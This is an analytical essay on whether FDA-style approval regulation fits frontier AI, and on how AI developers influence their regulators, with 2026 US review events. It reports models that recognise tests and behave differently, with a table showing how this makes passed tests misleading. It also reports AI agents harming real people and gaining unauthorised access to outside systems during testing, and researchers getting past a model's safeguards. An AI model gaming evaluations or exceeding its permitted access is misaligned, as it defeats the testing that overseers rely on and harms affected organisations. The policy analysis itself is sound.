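Business groups still complain mainly of delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) argues that the FDA turns down too many applications that it later approves, often because of problems at the factory. A later approval does not show that the refusal was a mistake, since the company may have fixed the factory in the meantime. The Chamber reports that reviews took over 29 months on average when user fees began, and that the median is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. About 70% of new medicines once reached patients abroad first, whereas about 70% now win their first approval in the United States. The long delays of the beta-blocker era are therefore poor evidence of how quickly the FDA works today.

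The FDA can be too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* describes a study of nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012, which found wide differences in performance among the agency's 12 review divisions. All the divisions work under the same fee law, and many of the same large companies apply to several of them, so industry capture of the FDA as a whole would not explain why they differ so much. Differences in the diseases, the strength of patient groups or the beliefs of a division's leaders might explain it, and Aduhelm suggests that leaders' beliefs can matter a great deal.

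## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for approval regulation

Approval regulation works for medicines partly because of conditions that the FDA did not create alone. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed these conditions and compared frontier AI against them. A regulator must be able to identify a product and the firm responsible for it, measure the product's risk with tests, see what firms are testing and developing, and stop firms that go ahead without permission. Carpenter and Ezell thought that AI did not yet meet these conditions well enough, and that the greatest obstacles were enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk.

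### A product that changes after release

Thousands of patients take the same molecule when they take a medicine, so a regulator can combine their results to predict what will happen to the next patient. AI developers and their customers, however, often change a model after its release. They can train it further on new data (fine-tuning) or connect it to software tools. Either change can produce behaviour that the original tests did not cover.

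In Carpenter and Ting's model, each trial adds to the record of a single, fixed product. Suppose an AI model has a record equivalent to 90 good results in 100 tests, and a customer then fine-tunes it. If the regulator gives the old results a tenth of their weight for the new version, the record shrinks to the equivalent of 9 good results in 10 tests. Expected quality is still 0.90, but the variance is about nine times higher, so the regulator has lost most of what it had learned.

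If the regulator treated every altered model as a new product, it would soon have too many to review. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same analysis, warns that the overloaded regulator would miss more dangers. A narrow definition of a new product would let some dangerous models escape review.

Size is an imperfect criterion for deciding which models to regulate. The 2023 executive order required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a threshold that excluded every model then in use, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Carpenter cites a 2023 survey of AI regulation by Neel Guha and others, who point out that better algorithms can give smaller models some of the abilities of frontier ones.

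This condition has become harder to meet since 2024, because people increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent's risk depends on its tools and permissions as well as on the model. The FDA faced a milder version of this problem when it had to decide which redesigned implantable defibrillators belonged in a new category.

### Who answers for the model

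The company that applies for approval of a drug is responsible for it, even if someone else discovered the molecule. The leading AI developers are also easy to identify, and by 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had made staff responsible for documenting how the companies assess catastrophic risks. But a business that builds a service on someone else's model may decide which safeguards to use without the developer's expertise or full access to the model. And when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and alter a copy.

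Both the familiarity advantage and a firm's incentive to stay on good terms with the regulator depend on repeated applications. A programmer who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no record with the regulator and no future application to protect.

Open weights also make approval irreversible. Merck could stop selling Vioxx, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model from other people's computers. Even a regulator that did not care about its reputation would therefore have reason to wait for stronger evidence, as the regulator does in Carpenter's 2004 model.

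In late 2026 the most capable models still come from a few companies, which helps a regulator find the firms it needs to review. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Reviewing only the leading companies could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but not for long unless the rules also covered open-weight models.

### Harms without known probabilities

Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many medicines put a heavy load on the liver, for instance, and researchers have measured liver damage for decades. Large trials then show how often it happens. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

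Sample size is less of a problem for AI, since a developer can run a model millions of times. It is harder to know what to look for and to make the tests resemble real use. Carpenter distinguishes harms that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to (what economists call Knightian uncertainty) from harms nobody has imagined. He also warns against assuming that the worst past harm is the worst possible.

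A simple formula from insurance shows what a regulator would need to know:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

X(t) is the total harm by time t, N(t) is the number of harmful events, and each Y is the cost of one event. Expected harm is the expected number of events multiplied by their average cost. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year more than the alternatives but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the annual chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million a year and the regulator should approve the model, but if it is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 billion a year and the regulator should refuse. If nobody knows which estimate is closer, the regulator cannot tell whether the model meets any approval standard, k. Carpenter's rule for when to stop reviewing also fails, because it requires an initial estimate of the danger and of how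 uncertain that estimate is.

Testers partly get around this by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that check how a bank would cope in a crisis. Such tests can find serious weaknesses, but only in situations that someone thought to try. The stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter proposes that people and AI systems write detailed disaster scenarios, much as armed forces run war games, so that testers know what to look for. He adds that a horrific scenario does not in itself justify the strictest response.

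Evaluations have improved since 2024. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Test results can also change a company's plans. OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

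But *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI website, reports that evaluations still often fail to predict real-world performance because scores are inflated or test conditions are unrealistic. Researchers have probably made more progress in measuring models' capabilities than in predicting how they will behave.

### When a model recognises a test

Patients and doctors can respond to being in a drug trial, so researchers often hide who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. An AI model, unlike a drug, may itself respond to being tested. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help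 people monitor AI systems are weakening.

This breaks the assumption of unbiased tests, on which both Carpenter and Ting's submission game and the consumer confidence model rely. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 20%. A safe model passes 95% of tests. An unsafe model passes 30% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and 95% of those it does. The table shows the chance that a model is unsafe, given that it has passed.

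| How often an unsafe model recognises a test | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Half the time | 14.1% | 6.6% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

A regulator that wrongly assumed models never recognise tests would estimate the risk at 0.8% after three passes, when the correct estimate could be 20%. Further passes would make the regulator more confident in its mistake. If it knew how often models recognised tests and how much this changed the results, it could correct for the bias.

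That information is scarce. In Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Some of the changes may be harmless, but outsiders cannot tell how far to discount the results.

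The assumption that tests are public is also in doubt. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish even its framework for vetting models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### What a regulator can see and stop

Besides the FDA, hospitals, statisticians and funders know about a new drug's human trials. Unapproved drugs are also hard to sell widely, because insurers will not pay for them. But this oversight has gaps. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that within five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

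AI developers can test a model privately and need not document every test. Carpenter and Ting assume that everyone sees each result, and their analysis changes if firms can hide failures. A product with a starting record of 2 successes in 10 has a 20% chance of passing one test. If the firm can run two tests and reveal only a success, its chance of having a success to report rises to 35%. The regulator would then overrate the product unless it allowed for the missing results.

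Checking on developers takes many skilled staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. By contrast, Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts the budget of the US government's centre for testing AI at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic assessment. The FDA's drug review programme spent more than 100 times as much in fiscal year 2025.

Frontier AI comes closer to meeting the condition that development be visible. Training a frontier model uses so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice, and a regulator could use their records to find unreported training runs. This method would not detect someone fine-tuning an existing model on a few machines, and it depends on cooperation from the countries where the data centres are.

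Cooperation between countries also matters more for AI than for drugs. A country that approves a dangerous drug mostly harms its own patients, but people anywhere could use a model from a loosely regulated country to attack computers abroad. Carpenter suggests that AI companies could watch one another, since drug companies already follow their competitors' work. Competitors would know what to look for, but they would also gain from false accusations.

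### Risks before release

A failed drug usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ting therefore assume that the regulator gains or loses nothing by refusing a product, and that a product the firm withdraws has no further effect. Neither assumption is reliable for AI, because someone could steal an unreleased model, and the developer can keep using it to write code or build its next model. A strict standard might lead firms to release fewer models without reducing the danger from those they don't release.

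Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before the company uses a model internally. Anthropic judges that internal use is more likely than outside use to cause a catastrophe through several kinds of misbehaviour in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. If that is right, a review just before release comes too late for much of this risk. It is better timed for misuse by customers, who gain access at release.

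Even testing frontier AI can cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a security test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind and resumed most of its evaluation work after tightening controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing.

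Drug law offers a precedent for acting earlier, since a company needs FDA clearance before giving a new compound to people. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI developers should similarly need approval before they start a large training run, make certain modifications or operate a large data centre.

A narrower proposal is to require an evaluation before a developer uses a model to help build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds this more practical than a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, but asks who would set the criteria. It is also unclear what a ban would cover, such as whether it would apply to a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training software.

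### The case for an FDA for AI

Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regulator for AI in 2023. The idea had reached the White House by May 2026, when the economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Another adviser ruled out formal licensing in July, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, made a proposal similar to Marcus's. He noted that a drug company spends about $1 billion to convince the FDA and said that AI should face at least that requirement, as IT之家 reports.

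The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but it makes a good case for borrowing from the FDA. People knew little about how drugs worked until companies needed evidence to sell them. A similar requirement could make AI developers document their models and show that the models help, a question that policymakers have neglected in favour of safety. The threat of keeping a product off the market also gives a regulator more influence than fines that a rich company can treat as a normal cost.

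The institute thinks FDA methods suit particular applications better than the general models underneath them. A regulator can compare an AI system for reading X-rays with a defined standard, but nobody can list every use of a general model. This argument is persuasive for ordinary products, but some risks require a review of the model itself. Someone who uses a general model to plan a cyberattack will not submit that application for approval, and a developer's internal use of a model may not count as an application at all.

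### The case against, and the replies

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned in 2023 that licensing AI would lead to technological stagnation. A 2026 follow-up, Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, argues that fear of blame would make a regulator too cautious, much as Henry Miller argued about drug regulation. It contrasts the 10–15 years a drug can take to develop with the 10–15 months an AI model is often in use.

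The comparison is partly misleading, because most of those years are spent developing the drug, not reviewing it. But even the FDA's median review time for priority drugs, 8 months, is more than half the useful life of most models, so a process as slow as the FDA's would be unworkable.

Out of Control adds that delaying a general-purpose model holds up progress in medicine, security and everything else people use it for. Type II errors could therefore be very harmful. Users would still have the previous models, however, so the loss from delay is only what the new model would have added.

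Critics also expect approval to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays. This would happen even if the regulator were neutral. A $10 million test would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but it would cost ten times as much as a $1 million fine-tuning project. Limiting the full requirements to the most expensive models would protect small firms, but it would also exempt cheap modifications that create new dangers.

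The Cato Institute (2026) warns that officials could use pre-approval to punish companies they dislike. The FDA's recent vouchers show that political bargains can affect the speed of a review. But Sexton argues that the current voluntary vetting already leaves the White House in control, and wants mandatory vetting for that reason. A voluntary scheme doesn't protect companies if officials can still pressure them, so clear criteria and a right of appeal probably matter more than whether the scheme is voluntary. American courts might also reject mandatory approval as a restriction on speech, since many models produce text and images.

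Guha and others object that researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. Carpenter replies that this would be just as much of a problem if companies regulated themselves. That is true, but a licensing regulator has to approve or reject on uncertain evidence, so poor measurements do more damage under licensing than under a rule that only requires firms to publish what they find.

### Whether the poor fit is temporary

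Carpenter and Ezell consider approval regulation possible for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 federal law let officials act against most drugs only after they were on sale, and the stricter laws that followed depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Regulators could similarly use reporting requirements for AI to learn how to define a model, which tests are informative and how often firms break the rules. Looser rules abroad also do not always force countries to relax their own. Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States but moved towards the American approach.

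Some of the conditions have improved since 2024. The main developers are easier to find because the industry is concentrated and uses computing on a large scale, and evaluators have more experience. A government could therefore require tests of the leading models more easily than before. But it would find it harder to rely on the results, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, agents are harder to define as products, and more of the risk may arise inside the developer.

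Better methods might solve these problems, but regulators may not have decades to learn. The United States strengthened its drug laws after disasters that the country survived. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from, which would leave regulators little chance to apply what they had learned.

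## How AI developers influence those who regulate them

Most rules for frontier AI are new or still in draft, so companies mainly try to influence the people who write them. A drug company wants the FDA to approve its product, whereas an AI developer may hope to decide whether approval is necessary, which models need it and what counts as a test. Capture is harder to show in AI than in drug regulation because regulators have made few decisions to compare. Seeking influence also amounts to capture only if companies get what they want and the public is harmed as a result.

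### What policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add to it, and asked which mattered most in AI.

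| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding research or supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model while publicising its best uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
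| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about corrosive capture, which would leave rules weak or absent, than about strict rules that shut out competitors.

The counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how much it changed policy. Experts are more likely to notice public arguments than private pressure, and the interviewer's list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience and excluded developers' own staff, who know most about what their companies intended. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no shared standard for judging whether policy had gone wrong.

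### Newer studies

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. These numbers are a poor guide to how common capture is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

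The list also includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what a product can do, both of which a company can do without changing any regulation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent or causes of capture, although they urge governments to treat it as an emergency. Their list is therefore more useful as a guide to what to investigate than as evidence of what has happened.

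In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the more specific worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, companies cited fewer than half as many sources as universities and civil society groups. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies. This agrees with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload.

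Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited about two-thirds more sources than the companies did, so the company figures understate what the industry supplied. Citations are also an incomplete measure of influence through information, because a developer can make claims about its own unreleased model without citing anything. Officials would find those claims the hardest to check.

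Tran and colleagues did not study whether the comments changed any policy. They cite Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text, so even a comment that an agency discusses at length may have had no effect.

### Lobbying

Federal filings show rapid growth in lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent roughly $18 million so far in 2026, more than the $15 million budget that Sexton gives for the US government's centre for testing AI.

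Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts $41.8 million in the first half of the year for 11 large companies and their main trade associations. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. These totals include lobbying on issues other than AI, such as children's online safety. They also depend on how spending is counted. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the second quarter, Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million.

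The filings are good evidence that companies sought influence, but they rarely show what a company asked for. The companies do not all want the same thing, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight.

The evidence that companies gained access is stronger. Issue One reports that the White House appointed the heads of Meta and Nvidia to its AI advisory council, along with Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI. It also says the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying to the Senate about child safety. If so, the companies received a valuable favour, but it concerned congressional scrutiny of social media, not the rules for frontier models.

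### Election money

AI companies and their investors have also spent money on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections, including gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors.

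The industry funded both sides of the argument about regulation. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that OpenAI's president and investors in the company financed a network, Leading the Future. A second network, Public First, supports tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, describes Anthropic's own donations as going to a super PAC, but Sledge reports that the company gave to an associated nonprofit and barred it from spending the money on elections. The gift may still have freed the network's other donors to pay for campaigning.

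The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who had written an AI regulation bill as a state legislator. Leading the Future opposed him, while groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million to help him, according to Earle. He lost in June, but that doesn't show that Leading the Future's money caused his defeat, especially since the two sides seem to have spent similar amounts. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

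Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, despite having $34 million in hand. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. However, cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so the combined result is weaker evidence about AI spending.

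Election results can miss the main effect of such money because they don't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of becoming the next target. Similarly, the FDA's refusals don't include drugs that firms abandon. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many officials interpreted a 2023 pledge by Andreessen's firm to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Researchers could look for a deterrent effect by checking whether legislators, particularly those who faced close primaries, sponsored fewer AI bills after the attacks on Bores.

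### Movement between government and developers

Wei and colleagues describe two people who moved from government to AI companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. In the United States, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Mistral sought influence through a former official, and Microsoft may have gained access by hiring the aide, but neither case shows that a move from government to industry changed a law.

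Companies also help pay for congressional staff with technical training. One expert said such staff make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could benefit the companies that pay, or it could mean that the staff spot badly designed rules. Congress would need similar staff with independent funding to tell the difference.

Officials who keep a financial stake in a company they might regulate have a more direct conflict of interest, because they could gain from a lenient decision without waiting for a job offer. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of movement between government and industry in their articles, and four involved officials who held such a stake while in office.

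No AI regulator has yet made enough decisions for a comparison like Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners. The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door already mattered, but some expected it to matter more once officials began enforcing rules.

### The EU code and California's bills

The EU's AI Act aims to promote the use of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Birhane and colleagues write that industry took part in drafting the code and that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Their source is a critical commentary.

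The code is the closest of these cases to capture, because the Act states a public purpose and the text reportedly moved away from it. Companies also had plenty of opportunity to press their views. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But the drafters might have dropped the human rights provisions for other reasons, such as the difficulty of testing for those harms or pressure from national governments. To find out whether industry pressure was the cause, researchers would need to compare successive drafts with what each company requested and check whether the drafters gave independent reasons for the changes.

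In July 2024, Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The legislature then amended it, partly as Anthropic had asked, and the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which took effect in 2026. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls SB 53 far weaker than SB 1047.

The amendments show that a company influenced the bill, since it asked for changes and got some of them. Whether they harmed the public depends on whether the original bill was better. One of the main changes limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. People who think catastrophic harms may be irreversible will see that as a serious loss, while those who expect officials to misjudge the risk may see it as an improvement.

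### Do safety rules protect the leading developers?

Some critics make the opposite charge, that developers who ask for regulation want to keep out competitors. The columnist Erick Erickson draws the comparison with airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of the same thing, and quotes the former diplomat James Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, includes Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival developer Cohere, among the critics. The argument runs as follows:

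1. Safety rules impose costs that do not shrink with the size of the company.
2. The leading developers can afford these costs more easily than their rivals, and have already paid some of them.
3. The rules therefore give the leading developers an advantage.
4. They ask for the rules in order to gain that advantage, and not to make AI safer.

The first three statements could all be true even if the fourth is false. The fourth infers a motive from an effect, as Stigler did. Some accusers also have an interest in the outcome, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own business.

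Anthropic says it wants rules because AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. In October 2026, someone leaked a federal bill that the company had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, replied that policymakers had asked what its published proposals would look like as legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for an unacceptable compromise. Cimino's reply explains why the company drafted the bill but does not address which companies would gain from it.

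Few of the experts interviewed in 2024 believed that developers were using AI policy to affect competition, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on the subject. One expert thought developers had no reason to seek barriers to competition because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since AI products now have more than a billion users and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Another expert argued that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep newcomers out. This is still a good argument about the most expensive models, but it doesn't apply to companies that adapt existing ones.

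*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers in recent decades. The election spending also suggests that regulation would not be a barrier protecting every leading developer, since OpenAI's president and investors would be unlikely to fund opposition to one. But a rule could help one leading developer against another. An expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

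Suppose a rule requires tests that cost $20 million a year. Company A already spends $18 million on them and asks for the rule.

| Company | Annual revenue | Already spends on the tests | Extra cost of the rule | Extra cost if small firms are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $18 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| B, a large rival | $10 billion | $3 million | $17 million | $17 million |
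| C, a small developer | $50 million | $0 | $20 million | $0 |

Unless C is exempt, the rule would take 40% of its revenue and could put it out of business. Exempting small firms avoids shutting them out, but A keeps its advantage over B. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, which apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic backed the law to suppress start-ups, but it does not rule out an advantage over large rivals.

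We also can't infer A's motive from its low extra cost, because a company that cared about safety would have started testing before the law required it and would also have a low extra cost. As with any incumbent that asks for strict rules, A's motive is easier to judge from its response to a provision that would cost A more than it would cost B. If A relies heavily on its own models to build their successors, a rule on internal use would be such a provision.

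By this test the record on Anthropic is mixed. A company that wanted the highest possible barrier had reason to support the original SB 1047. Anthropic's preference for a milder law is consistent with a sincere belief in lighter regulation, but also with a wish to make its existing practices compulsory while having to change little itself. It would be more informative to know whether the company has supported any provision that would force it to change more than its main rivals.

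A rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model should be examined separately. It favours developers that keep their weights private, because those that publish them cannot comply, but the danger of a release that cannot be undone is also a legitimate reason for the rule.

Coordination between competitors raises a similar problem. Mills reports that a Senate bill from July 2026 would create a narrow antitrust exemption to let AI developers share information about threats. The case for sharing is strong when attackers use the same method against several companies. But if only the leading developers could join, they would gain a security advantage over everyone else. Opening the arrangement to smaller developers would keep most of the safety benefit and remove much of the reason to suspect that it favors the leaders.

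### Dependence on developers for information

Government evaluators may need access to a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. They also benefit from the developer's knowledge of how the model behaves, and may need the developer's computing power to run large tests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

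A company can affect the result of a test without lying about it. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and evaluators have a 10% chance of finding it on each day of testing. They have a 41% chance of finding it within five days and an 88% chance within twenty. If the developer sets the length of their access, it largely determines how much they learn. The FDA is in a stronger position because it can refuse to approve a product.

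Independent researchers only partly solve the problem, because many also depend on industry for money or computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies can influence what researchers study and then cite the lack of evidence as a reason to delay regulation. Requests for more evidence can still be legitimate, since regulators need to know whether a rule would work, but a company that sincerely wants the evidence should be willing to let outsiders gather it.

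Developers can have good reasons to restrict access, such as preventing theft of a model's weights. To see whether a company is exploiting its control, evaluators could compare their access with that of its own safety staff. Security might explain why outsiders must work on the company's premises, but it would not explain why they get a weaker version of the model or never see the results of failed tests.

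## The United States government's review of frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and shared it with only a few partners. In the eight months since, the US government has set up a process for reviewing such models, imposed restrictions that took two of them off the market, held back a third, and agreed on voluntary commitments with six companies. Officials deny that they license AI, and they have kept most of the rules secret.

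### The June order

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security in May. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to start, apparently after phone calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the delay to Trump's concern that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

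The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for classified tests of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The order counts this period back from the release to partners, though PBS describes it as coming before public release, which may happen later.

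The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. This is narrower than a promise not to restrict models, because it leaves the government's powers under other laws untouched. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the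 letter came from the Commerce Department. The government has not published the letter.

Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the events are portrayed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same code.

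That comparison does not show that the government overreacted. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A small gap in the safeguards might have been a sign of a larger one, even if nothing dangerous had come through yet. But in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that officials gave only verbal evidence, which is weak support for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

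Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a large amount of computing power.

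### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

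In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it had complied with the request as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for the broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

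### A secret framework and a public accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they disclosed very little.

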